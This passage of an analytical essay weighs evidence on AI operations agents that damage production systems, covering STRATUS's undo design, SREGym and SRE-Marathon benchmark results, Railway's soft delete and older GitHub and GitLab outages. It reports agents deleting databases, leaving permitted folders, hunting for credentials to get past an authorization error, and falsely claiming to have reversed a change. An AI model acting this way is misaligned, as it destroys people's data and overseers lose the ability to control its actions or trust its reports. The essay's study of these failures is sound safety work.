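Severity also rises partway through the two successful repairs, so a rule that stopped the agent at the first increase would have blocked them. This is a good reason to test severity only at the end. But the intermediate values, which Chen and colleagues call "hidden", are hidden only from the other agents. Customers are still affected when severity reaches 24 and 30, and STRATUS may retry a repair up to nine times. In the paper's illustration of the undo stack, nearly six minutes pass between the agent's first change and the last reversal.

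The proof also assumes that the system changes only when an agent changes it. But a fault can spread while the diagnosis agent is reading logs, and severity can then pass *b* even if STRATUS makes no mistake. The rule limits only the harm, as measured by severity, that the agent adds to an incident.

### What undo contributed in tests

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which inject faults into running cloud systems for an agent to repair. AIOpsLab has 13 repair problems and ITBench has 18. The table compares STRATUS with the agent that comes with each benchmark.

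| Model | AIOpsLab: STRATUS | AIOpsLab: its own agent | ITBench: STRATUS | ITBench: its own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 46.2% | 50.0% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 7.7% | 19.4% | Unknown |
| Llama 3.3 | 23.1% | 15.4% | 28.0% | 5.7% |

They then removed parts of the GPT-4o version to find out what each contributed.

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.2% | 50.0% |
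| Retries, but no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved nine problems with undo and three without it. Without undo, each new attempt started from the mess the last one had left, and seldom worked. On ITBench, undo made no difference to the success rate. In eight of the 18 problems, restarting the affected pods removed the injected fault, so STRATUS could clear the alert by restarting them one after another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work for lasting faults such as a misconfiguration, which is what the shop had.

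These figures count repaired faults and do not measure damage. They show that undo can help an agent finish a repair, but the claim that undo keeps the system safe still depends on the proof and its assumptions. The retries also took time. With GPT-4o, STRATUS averaged 812 seconds per AIOpsLab problem, against 223 for the benchmark's own agent.

### The same agent with newer models

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both date from 2024 and are far behind the models that companies use now. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on STRATUS, reran it with newer models on *SREGym*, their benchmark of 90 problems. They tested each agent with and without noise, meaning brief, unrelated disturbances such as a pod restarting or a slow network.

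| Agent | Model | Faults repaired, quiet | Faults repaired, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) | GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| STRATUS | Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% |

Clark and colleagues credit undo and retry for the 78.5%, the best result in the test. They also provide the most direct evidence that an agent can repair a fault after misdiagnosing it. In the quiet system, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 repaired 61.5% of the faults it had at first misdiagnosed. It needed an average of 3.8 attempts in those cases, compared with 1.9 when the diagnosis was right.

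However, Claude Code, using the same model as STRATUS but without its undo mechanism, repaired 54.1% of the faults it had misdiagnosed. With noise, it outperformed STRATUS, 60.4% to 44.3%. The two agents differ in many ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of undo as the earlier AIOpsLab test did. But it suggests that a stronger model can often recover from a wrong first diagnosis without a formal undo mechanism.

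Clark and colleagues found that STRATUS often ran out of time in the noisy system. Noise could also make the commit test give the wrong result. STRATUS may undo a good repair if an unrelated alert appears during it and raises severity enough, and a useless or slightly harmful repair may pass the test if an unrelated alert clears by itself.

None of these tests took place in a production system, and production systems are noisy. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of reliability research, classifies the evidence for STRATUS as benchmark-level and adds that every report of an operations agent in production comes from the company that built the agent.

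### A deletion that passes the test

Severity doesn't include lost data. In the shop example, an agent could correct the port, or delete the namespace and rebuild it from the repository. With the same made-up weights as before, both repairs get the same score.

| State of the shop | Alerts | Violations | Unhealthy machines | Severity | Past orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout in a crash loop | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | Intact |
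| Port corrected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Intact |
| Namespace deleted and rebuilt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Lost |

Both repairs reduce severity from 5 to 0, so both pass the commit test. A deletion that only silenced the alerts could also pass if none of the shop's service-level agreements measured completed payments.

To decide when it may stop working, STRATUS also checks whether the alert has cleared, whether the system's components are healthy and whether test requests succeed. In one AIOpsLab problem, every pod looked healthy but 115 of 117 test requests failed, so STRATUS kept going until it found that the service was running the wrong program. Such requests would reveal a missing checkout, but they would reveal a missing order history only if someone had included a request for an old order.

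STRATUS therefore relies on a different part of its design to protect data. It is supposed to refuse any action that can't be undone, or replace it with one that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it, and blocks namespace deletion altogether. This brings the position closer to the view that permissions are to blame, because somebody has to decide in advance which actions the agent may take.

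It is hard to determine which actions can be undone. Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may miss some destructive actions, and that perfect undo is difficult where an application's own data or outside systems are involved. For example, deleting a volume claim looks reversible because Kubernetes can recreate the claim from its description, but the description doesn't include the stored data, so the new claim may get an empty disk.

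A narrower design avoids part of this problem. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) describes a controller that takes a snapshot before an agent's change, watches service levels for some seconds and reverses the change if they get worse. It handles only one resource at a time, and only deployments, configuration files and stored passwords or keys. These don't normally hold customers' records, so restoring an old copy almost completely undoes a change. After two reversals in the same incident, the controller holds the third attempt for a person.

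### Other people's work

Restoring an earlier state can destroy data. STRATUS's lock keeps its agents from interfering with one another, but it doesn't stop customers from placing orders or engineers from editing files. If an agent changes a working shop's database at noon and restores the noon snapshot at 12:10, the shop loses ten minutes of orders.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) ran small experiments in which an agent edited a file, another writer made a legitimate change, and the agent's edit then had to be removed. Restoring the earlier snapshot erased the later work in all eight cases. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the later work when the two changes were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

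In a database test, an agent created a table and another writer added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action made the database look exactly as it had before, but it also deleted the other writer's row. Under STRATUS's definition, this would be a faithful undo because it restored the recorded state. Waghmare and Sufi picked cases that were likely to expose such problems, so their results show that undo can fail this way but don't measure how often it does.

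They set three conditions for an exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever performs the undo must already have the authority to write that state back, without needing another person. No one outside can have seen the changed state or acted on it. They conclude that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone.

### Payments and messages

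The third condition rules out much of what a business does with its computers. Suppose an agent restarts the shop's refund program, and the program sends a batch of refunds a second time. Restoring the program's earlier state doesn't bring the money back. The shop can ask customers to return it. This is a *compensation*, a new action meant to offset an old one. As *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out, a compensation can fail and may not reverse every consequence. Some effects, such as an email that someone has read, have no compensation.

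An alternative is to hold such effects back until the rest of the work has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) compared this with other methods in 500 trials where a task failed or the system abandoned it, so the task's message should not have been sent.

| Method | Messages sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| No protection | 100% |
| Compensation afterwards | 80% |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 40% |
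| Holding the message until the task commits | 0% |
| Holding, but with messages wrongly labelled | 60% |

Holding messages did not block legitimate ones in a parallel test, where all 500 arrived. But the method depends on someone labelling each kind of action correctly, and on the agent having no other route to the outside world. It also works poorly for some repairs. For example, an agent fixing a payment service can't use a payment that is still on hold to check whether the service works.

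Few agents have a mechanism for undoing their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Railway's 48-hour window

An agent that has lost track of its actions is also a poor choice to undo them. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. It tried to move the files there one at a time, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse the move, it looked for the files in the folder it had never created. STRATUS reduces this danger because its undo agent works mechanically through recorded states. Vanlightly recommends going further and keeping recovery in separate systems that don't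 depend on the agent.

In August 2025, Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, introduced a *soft delete* for disk volumes (Railway, 2025). A soft delete takes effect only after a waiting period in which the customer can cancel it. Deleting a volume had previously been final, but customers now had 48 hours to restore a deleted volume with one click.

The recovery window covered only deletions made in Railway's dashboard, the website where people manage their projects. *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, concerns a customer who lost a volume on 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee explained that the window did not apply to the API, which scripts and agents use, and that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, as its documentation stated. People, who could read a warning before they clicked, therefore had more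 protection than an agent that could delete a volume with a single request.

On 1 May, a week after PocketOS lost its database, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours. Its stated reason was that a person hesitates before a bad command, while an agent "calls the next tool". According to Abdelwahab, Railway also began delaying the deletion of a volume's backups.

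This kind of undo, like a limit on permissions, works whatever the agent concluded. It needs no record of earlier states, and even a powerful token can't bypass it. In August 2026 a customer complained in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) that a volume was still there although every attempt to delete it had reported success. Railway's support bot replied that the volume was in its 48-hour window, which not even staff could shorten. The complaint also suggests a small new risk, that an agent might mistake the waiting volume for a failed deletion and try something more drastic.

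The two-day window also lets people recover from damage that STRATUS's commit test misses. If an agent deletes the shop's order history and severity falls to zero, STRATUS does not undo the deletion, but a person can if they notice the missing orders within two days. A deletion over a weekend may go unnoticed for too long. A volume deleted at 6 p.m. on a Friday is permanently lost at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen.

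A soft delete doesn't keep the service running, so the car rental companies that relied on PocketOS still couldn't have seen their bookings until someone restored the volume. It also doesn't help when an agent damages the data inside a volume without deleting the volume, as seems to have happened at Replit.

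## Whether AI agents add a new danger or repeat an old one

Narrow roles, approval gates and soft deletes existed before AI agents, because people and ordinary programs have long been able to destroy data by mistake. Amazon similarly said that the Cost Explorer outage could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Two accidents that predate AI agents, one caused by a program and one by a person, help test that claim.

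### GitHub's failover in 2012

In August 2012 GitHub, which stores code for software developers, moved its main database to a cluster of three servers. The active server handled the site's changes, and a standby kept a copy. Management software ran health checks on the active server and, if they failed, gave the active role to another server, a step called *failover*.

GitHub (2012) reported that a change to its database's structure on 10 September put more load on the active server than its engineers had seen from such changes before. The server was still working, but was so busy that it failed its health checks. The failover software stopped the database there and made another server active. That server had little of the data it needed in memory, so it struggled under the same traffic and failed its checks too. The software then made the first server active again. An engineer ended the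 cycle by switching off the health checks and automatic failover.

This fixed Monday's problem but led to another on Tuesday. The automation had stopped before it could set the standby to copy from the right server, so the standby's data were out of date. When the engineer turned the automation back on, it crashed and the cluster split in two. One part contained only the outdated server, which the software made active. Seven minutes later GitHub's engineers powered it off, which took down the whole site.

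Over the two days, GitHub was down for an hour and 46 minutes and very slow for another hour. During the seven minutes, its main database and its other data stores went out of sync. Some users saw other people's events on their dashboards, and outsiders could open 16 private code repositories.

GitHub concluded that any member of its operations team would have refused these failovers if asked. From then on, only the team could start a failover on the main database. *Automated Database Failover Is Weird but not Evil*, a reply published on Planet MySQL, objected that people are not at their best when woken at 3:30 a.m.

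### GitLab's wrong server in 2017

GitLab runs a similar service. Its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) reports that heavy load on 31 January 2017 left the secondary server, a standby copy, too far behind the primary to catch up. Engineers had to empty the secondary's data directory and copy everything from the primary again.

The copying program seemed to hang without any useful output. After a few tries it reported an error about a limit on connections, so the engineers raised the limit. The database then failed to restart until they lowered another setting, and the copying program still hung. About half an hour after the first attempt, an engineer guessed that the failed runs had left files behind and decided to empty the directory again.

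The program was behaving normally. It waits silently until the primary starts sending data, but this was not clear from GitLab's instructions or the official documentation, and the colleague who knew was not there. The engineer then ran the deletion on the primary by mistake and stopped it a second or two after noticing, but it had already removed about 300 GB.

The engineer misidentified the cause and ran the command on the wrong target. The same command would have done little harm on the secondary, which already needed rebuilding. The engineer reasoned much like the agent in the invented shop.

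GitLab found that it had no nightly backups. A mismatch between software versions had been making them fail, and the mail system had rejected the warnings. GitLab recovered most of the data from a snapshot that an engineer had taken six hours earlier for an unrelated test. Restoring it took about 18 hours, mostly because the disks were slow. GitLab lost the changes made since the snapshot, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

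GitLab chose a different remedy from GitHub's. It helped engineers see which server they were using, but put most of its effort into recovery, with hourly snapshots and monitored backups. It argued that a safer deletion command would protect against only one of many ways to lose data. The dispute over whether to require approval for actions or make them easier to undo is therefore older than AI agents.

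### What changes with an agent

Amazon is right about much of this. Without any AI involved, GitLab's engineers misread a fault, tried one repair after another, picked the wrong server and found their backups useless. But agents make the same kind of mistake. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data.

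AI agents and older automation differ in the range of actions they can take. GitHub's *Today's Downtime* describes automation that responded to a suspected fault "the only way it knows how", by powering down the active database server and starting the database on the standby. Software like this can do serious damage, but its owner can list the actions it might take and disable the dangerous ones.

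A language-model agent takes actions that nobody scripted, so it can make mistakes that nobody would have thought to write a rule against. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) describe a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a small dataset. The agent chose a database costing $375 a month to hold 35 megabytes, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill.

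Agents also look for workarounds when something blocks them. A conventional script that gets an authorization error usually stops or retries the request. In another of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases, an agent debugging a service that had returned such an error searched the developer's computer for credentials, found secrets in a settings file and put them into a new request. People look for workarounds too, as GitLab's engineers did for half an hour, but an engineer would know that using a stranger's password is a different kind of step from raising a connection limit.

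An agent can also shorten the time between meeting an obstacle and ordering a deletion. The deletion itself is fast whether a person or an agent orders it, as the 300 GB deleted at GitLab shows. But GitLab's half-hour of failed attempts gave colleagues a chance to step in, even though nobody with the right knowledge did. An agent can delete a disk before anyone knows there is a problem.

An AI agent combines a script's speed with a person's freedom to improvise. Neither trait is new, but a safeguard that relies on a script's predictability or a person's slowness may fail against an agent that has both.

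Agents can also give false reports of their own work. In one case from the study, a developer told an agent to add new code without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, which stopped the system from starting, and then wrote that it had reversed the change when it hadn't. Failover software doesn't produce reassuring summaries of work it hasn't done. After a deletion, a false summary could mislead a customer during the hours when the deletion could still be cancelled.

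### What the counts contain

Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 issues from the official GitHub pages of 13 AI coding systems. Issues are public complaints and requests that users file. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, which left 789. Human reviewers then removed setup errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs, and confirmed 547 failures. An issue could fall into several categories.

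| Category | Share of the 547 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 40.4% | Editing existing files when told only to add new code |
| Destructive operation | 24.5% | Deleting 3,421 lines of working code |
| Bypassing an access control | 18.3% | Leaving the permitted folder to edit another project |
| Losing track of context | 16.3% | Relying on eight-day-old notes about a live website |
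| Claiming work without evidence | 15.7% | Reporting a reversal that never happened |

The reviewers found system degradation in 75.1% of the failures and data loss in 31.1%, and rated 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical in severity. These figures cover far more than production accidents. Several of the examples concern a developer's own code, which no customers depend on.

More than 65% of the failures arose during bug fixing or setup and configuration, the tasks closest to operations work. Al Hasan and Biswas infer that permission to change things makes a breakdown more likely. Their data can't establish that, and they acknowledge in their limitations section that they cannot estimate failure probabilities for any task. Perhaps developers ask agents to fix bugs more often than they ask for documentation.

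Their severity figures are more useful here because they don't depend on how common each task is. High or critical failures made up 65.1% of reported failures in bug fixing and 68.4% in setup, compared with less than half in documentation and optimization. Users may not report minor slips in bug fixes, though, which could inflate the bug-fixing figure.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) reports 344 cases of damage relevant to companies, 188 of which involved no outside attacker. Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, used Claude Opus 4.7 to sort them and reviewed the results by hand. The report is by Cyera, a security vendor that sells products for controlling what AI agents can reach and therefore benefits from alarm about them.

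The list includes 65 deletions of data or code, but also robotaxis that stopped in traffic and losses by trading programs. Its three main categories add up to 218, and Cyera does not explain how that total relates to the 188. Cyera also says some recent data were permanently lost in the PocketOS case, although Railway recovered them. Cyera used GitHub complaints about Claude Code, as did Al Hasan and Biswas, so the two sets may overlap and should not be added together.

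Cyera drew many of its records from public incident databases, which have their own limits. The AI Incident Database collects reports of individual events, such as the Cost Explorer outage. The OECD runs a monitor that classifies news stories. Its entry *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) treats an article about both experiments and continuing attacks as one event, and the explanation of why the story counts as an incident is labeled "AI generated". The number of entries in the OECD monitor therefore depends on what agents do, what journalists cover, and how a model classifies the articles.

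### The autumn 2026 reports

Two widely shared stories from the autumn show that an entry in such a list may rest on little evidence. On 25 September, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relayed a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The source was a Reddit post that had since been deleted. Three weeks later, TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* described the files as a personal project. There is no public confirmation of the loss, its cause or the agent's reasoning, and no sign that any customer depended on the files, though the story may well be true.

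The second story concerned *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on the Swedish channel TV4 on 22 November. On 14 October the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent into a server and that the agent had deleted the entire edited season. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" and a delay, but told the paper it knew nothing about AI being involved.

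TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an AI agent had acted independently and blamed the "human factor". Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that a person might still have been using an AI tool. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, later reported on 19 October that an investigation by TV4 had found human error and no AI involvement.

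TV4's finding is better evidence than the anonymous claim, though the broadcaster was describing an accident at its own supplier. Nobody disputes that the edited season is gone. Lindqvist said that the backup had failed but the raw footage survived, so the editors have to cut the series again for broadcast in 2027. A list of AI deletions compiled from the headlines of 14 October would have included this incident. Without the claim about AI, a failed backup at a television company would probably not have made international news.

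### Why none of this gives a rate

Calculating how often agents do such damage requires knowing how many times they had the chance to do it. Dividing the 547 failures by the 16,586 issues gives 3.3%, but that is only the share of complaints and requests that passed the filter. It leaves out every task that went well and produced no complaint.

Suppose, for illustration, that agents made ten million changes to companies' systems during the period Cyera studied. Its 188 cases would then amount to one in about 53,000 changes. With a billion changes, they would amount to one in 5.3 million. If only one case in a hundred became public, the true rates would be a hundred times higher, or about one in 530 and one in 53,000. The same count could therefore come from agents too unreliable for any company to give database access or from agents that rarely err.

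The share of accidents that becomes public is unknown and varies. Companies have reasons to keep an accident quiet, especially if they recovered the data. Halamish and Tokarev expect that they saw only a fraction of the cases. By contrast, users of a popular tool with a public complaints page report many problems, which is one reason Claude Code features so heavily in the GitHub study.

Trends are also hard to interpret. Cyera found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a steep rise from December, which it links to companies' adoption of coding agents. More use would produce more accidents even if each agent became safer, and more interest from journalists would increase the number reported.

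To judge whether agents are more dangerous than people, we would also need a *matched human baseline*, meaning how often engineers cause similar damage when they do the same work with the same access. The GitHub and GitLab accidents can't provide one, because they are two cases that became famous when the companies described them unusually openly. No one has counted the similar accidents that engineers didn't disclose.

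A company that uses both AI agents and human engineers could compare them by recording every change to production, whether an agent or a person made it, and whether it caused an outage or lost data. It would also need to compare tasks of similar difficulty. If it gave agents the routine restarts and kept the difficult database repairs for its senior engineers, the agents would look safer regardless of how well they would have handled the harder work.

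## Whether better diagnosis would prevent the damage

If wrong diagnoses lead to deletions, agents that find causes more reliably should delete less by mistake. Tests of operations agents only partly support the idea that rapid improvement in models will solve the problem by itself. A correct diagnosis makes a successful repair more likely, but agents often fail to repair a fault even after diagnosing it correctly. After each failed repair, they may try something more drastic.

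### Repairs that outnumber correct diagnoses

In SREGym, the benchmark on which Clark and colleagues reran STRATUS, an agent submits a written diagnosis and then tries to repair the fault. A language model grades the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether it names the component where the fault began. Ordinary software then checks whether the live system has recovered. Without background noise, the highest success rate was 72.6% for diagnosis and 78.5% for repair.

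Those two figures belong to different agents, Claude Code and STRATUS, both running Claude Sonnet 4.6. STRATUS diagnosed 61.5% of the faults correctly but repaired 78.5%. In 54.8% of runs it got both right, and in another 23.7% it repaired the fault after a wrong diagnosis. Those runs made up three in ten of its successful repairs.

Clark and colleagues saw this happen in two ways. Some agents matched a familiar symptom to a repair that usually works, without understanding the cause. Others noticed that the fault persisted, thought of another explanation and tried again.

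The first way occasionally worked on *metastable failures*, in which a brief disturbance causes a breakdown that sustains itself. In one SREGym problem, requests time out during a short shortage of processing power, and programs retry each one up to 30 times. The retries then keep the system overloaded after the shortage ends. No agent identified both the faulty setting and the resource limit behind any of these failures, but correcting the setting and restarting the services sometimes cleared them. On the 13 problems with kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked, Claude Code diagnosed 38.5% and repaired 74.4%.

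A shop that wants its checkout working again may not care whether the agent understood the fault. But these scores don't show what else the agent changed, so a needlessly broad reset can count as much as a precise correction. Delete commands made up 5% to 11% of the agents' changes, though many may have removed only temporary pods that the agents had created for testing.

The same results allow a rough estimate of how much perfect diagnosis would help, assuming agents would then repair faults as often as they now do after a correct diagnosis.

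| Agent and model, without noise | Faults repaired now | Faults repaired when the diagnosis was correct |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 89.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 76.2% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 67.9% |

On that assumption, perfect diagnosis would eliminate between a third and a half of the failed repairs. The true share is probably lower, because the faults that agents diagnose correctly are likely also easier to repair.

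### The first plausible fault

Clark and colleagues found that agents tend to blame the first plausible oddity. Background noise gives them more oddities to blame, and it lowered the diagnosis rate of every agent tested. Claude Code's rate fell from 72.6% to 62.6%.

In one run, a faulty setting made programs spend much of their time clearing memory. The agent found a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services and attributed it to a network rule adding 150 milliseconds in each direction, but no such rule existed. It proposed network repairs and never restarted the affected programs, although a restart might have restored the service.

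In another problem, a database had an invalid password. The programs that used it kept crashing, and agents often blamed a memory shortage, even though they had seen that a basic network connection to the database succeeded while the program's own connection failed, which points to the password. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times and still settled on memory. More evidence wouldn't have helped this agent much, because it already had enough to doubt its explanation.

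The failing disk may be the most worrying case for stored data. Databases crashed with "input/output error" because reads from the underlying disk sometimes failed. In nine runs without noise, no agent identified the disk as the cause. The agents attributed the crashes to dropped connections, heavy traffic or the application's error handling. An agent that doesn't identify the disk as a possible cause has no reason to copy the data off it before rebuilding the database.

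### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A diagnosis can also be correct by luck. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) argues that tests which score only the final answer miss whether the agent worked out how the fault spread. OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark by Fang and colleagues, checks both. According to *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), agents in OpenRCA 2.0 named a correct root-cause service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path from the fault to its symptoms only 61.5% of the time. If both figures cover the same cases, at least 19% of the correct answers lacked a verified path. *Beyond Fault Localization* reports a similar gap in its own tests, and *DataTrace* (2026) describes lucky guesses by agents that trace errors in data.

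Different faults in the same service need different repairs. An agent could correctly blame a hypothetical shop's checkout service just because the alerts come from there. It would give the same answer whether the cause was a wrong port, a memory leak or corrupt data, but only corrupt data could justify replacing the disk's contents.

Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), a benchmark built with IBM, penalizes agents for blaming healthy components. In each of its 59 tasks, an agent examines a saved snapshot of a broken system and lists the components that caused the fault. It scores zero if it misses any of them. Otherwise, its score is the share of listed components that were causes, so an agent that found the only cause of every fault but also listed one healthy component each time would score 50%. The best model in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%.

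Longer investigations did not produce better answers. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Models that investigated longer tended to add symptoms to their lists of causes. With write access, such a model might restart or rebuild any healthy component on its list.

Snapshots can't show what happens after a wrong diagnosis. ORCA-bench, which tests readiness for on-call work, has a similar limit. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) classes it with benchmarks that present a fixed incident through simulated tools or a recording. An agent in such a test can't break anything or learn from a failed repair.

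### Sixty faults in an hour

SRE-Marathon, a benchmark by Tian and colleagues, puts an agent in charge of a live application with simulated customers. It uses three applications, with 11, 20 and 41 services. Software injects about sixty faults over an hour, at a rate that rises fourfold, and the agent then has another half-hour with no new faults. On average about six faults are active at once, with a peak of 10 or 11. Each fault lasts between four and twelve minutes before the benchmark removes it.

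Nobody tells the agent that a fault has begun. Every two minutes it receives all the alerts so far and its own saved notes, and it has up to 110 seconds to investigate and act. Some faults come from code changes that look sensible and pass the service's tests. One such change adds a check that reads only the whole-number part of a price, so it rejects anything that costs less than a dollar.

The benchmark scores three stages for each fault:

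- *Correlation* means grouping alerts into incidents. The agent gets credit if an incident it reports contains an alert from the fault, but each incident can count for only one fault.
- *Localization* means naming exactly which service is faulty and what in it is responsible, such as a file or a setting.
- *Repair* means making a change that restores the system before the benchmark removes the fault. The system also has to stay healthy until then.

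For each fault, let *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 if the agent succeeds at correlation, localization and repair respectively, and 0 if it fails. The fault's score is (*a* + *ab* + *abc*) / 3, so later stages count only if the earlier ones succeeded. The Marathon-Score is the average of these scores, multiplied by 100, and halved if the agent attempts a forbidden operation. An agent that grouped every fault's alerts correctly and did nothing else would score 33.3.

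Tian and colleagues compared ten methods, nine of which used a language model. They ran each of the nine with two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Model | Correlated | Located | Repaired | Marathon-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook | None | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| ORBIT | GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 25.9 |
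| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 14.3 |

The winner, Keep-agent, groups most alerts by fixed rules and calls a language model once per turn to diagnose faults and plan repairs. Runbook, which came second and had the highest repair rate (2.4%), uses no language model. It looks up each alert in a table and carries out the one action listed there, such as restoring the previous version after a rise in errors. Only Keep-agent took any fault through all three stages, which it did three times in six runs.

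Schedules vary a good deal, but on a different random schedule, ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, still repaired only 5.1% of the faults.

### The right service and the wrong remedy

Keep-agent located 49.1% of faults but repaired only 1.7%, for two main reasons. With Kimi K2.5, there were about a third of the faults that it located but did nothing to the faulty service. When it did act, the action rarely fixed the fault. The other methods had similar trouble. With the same model, 44 of ReAct's 46 actions were on faults it never repaired. Tian and colleagues conclude that agents usually reach the right service but choose a remedy that doesn't fix it.

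More faults also led to more reporting. ReAct's calls to the reporting tool rose from 3.9 to 35.5 per turn during the run, while its calls to read from the system rose only from 8.9 to 13.8.

Two runs with the same type of fault show how much the choice of remedy matters. In both, a deployment pointed to a bad image, and the right repair was to roll back to the previous version. Keep-agent identified the service and the cause, and rolled back three minutes after the fault began. The service recovered within another five minutes.

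Claude Code, running on one of the two test models instead of one of Anthropic's, also found the right service, but it first tried two configuration changes that did not help. It then tried to change the service's description, and a policy layer outside the agent rejected the change. It rolled back in minute 52, two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, which was too late for the repair to take effect.

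In a real shop the bad image would have stayed in place, so the late rollback would probably have worked, though the delay would have prolonged the outage. But when an agent has already located a fault and then tries three wrong repairs, any of them could do damage, and better localization wouldn't remove that risk.

### Worse than doing nothing

Tian and colleagues measured harm in two ways. *Intervention risk* is the share of an agent's actions that fell outside the services that the incident could have affected, with any attempt at a forbidden operation added to the count. *Service degradation* measures the effect on customers:

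*D* = ∫ min(1, *e*(*t*) + *ℓ*(*t*)) *q*(*t*) d*t*

Here *e* is the share of requests that fail at time *t*, *ℓ* is the share that take longer than 2.5 seconds, and *q* is the number of requests per second. *D* is roughly the number of failed or slow requests over the whole run. Tian and colleagues divide it by the *D* from a run in which nobody acts on the same schedule of faults. If there were 240 failed or slow requests when nobody acted and 300 with the agent at work, the result would be 125%, meaning the agent left customers worse off.

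| Method | Model | Actions outside the affected services | Degradation, compared with no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | Kimi K2.5 | 1.5% | 150.5% |
| Codex | Kimi K2.5 | 17.1% | 131.7% |
| ReAct | GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.9% | 100.8% |
| RAG | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0% | 93.5% |
| ORBIT | Kimi K2.5 | No actions | 92.8% |
| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 86.9% |
| OpsMem | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0% | 77.4% |

How often an agent acts outside the affected services often doesn't match how customers fare. RAG, which collects data and makes one plan per turn, almost never acted outside the affected services with Kimi K2.5, yet it left customers worse off than any other method did. More than a third of ReAct's actions with GPT-5.6 Luna were out of scope, and customers were about as badly off as if it had done nothing. Checking scope catches actions on the wrong service but not harmful remedies applied to the right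 one, so a company that checked only scope would have missed the harm RAG did.

The degradation figures are also noisy. ORBIT never changed anything, so its result should have been 100%, but it was 92.8% with one model and 98.6% with the other. Differences of several points may therefore be due to chance. OpsMem made only five changes in three runs with Kimi K2.5, yet its figure was 124.3%. Either those few changes did a lot of harm or chance can move the figure by much more than ORBIT's results suggest. RAG's 150.5% is harder to dismiss as chance, although it too rests on a comparison with a single no-action recording.

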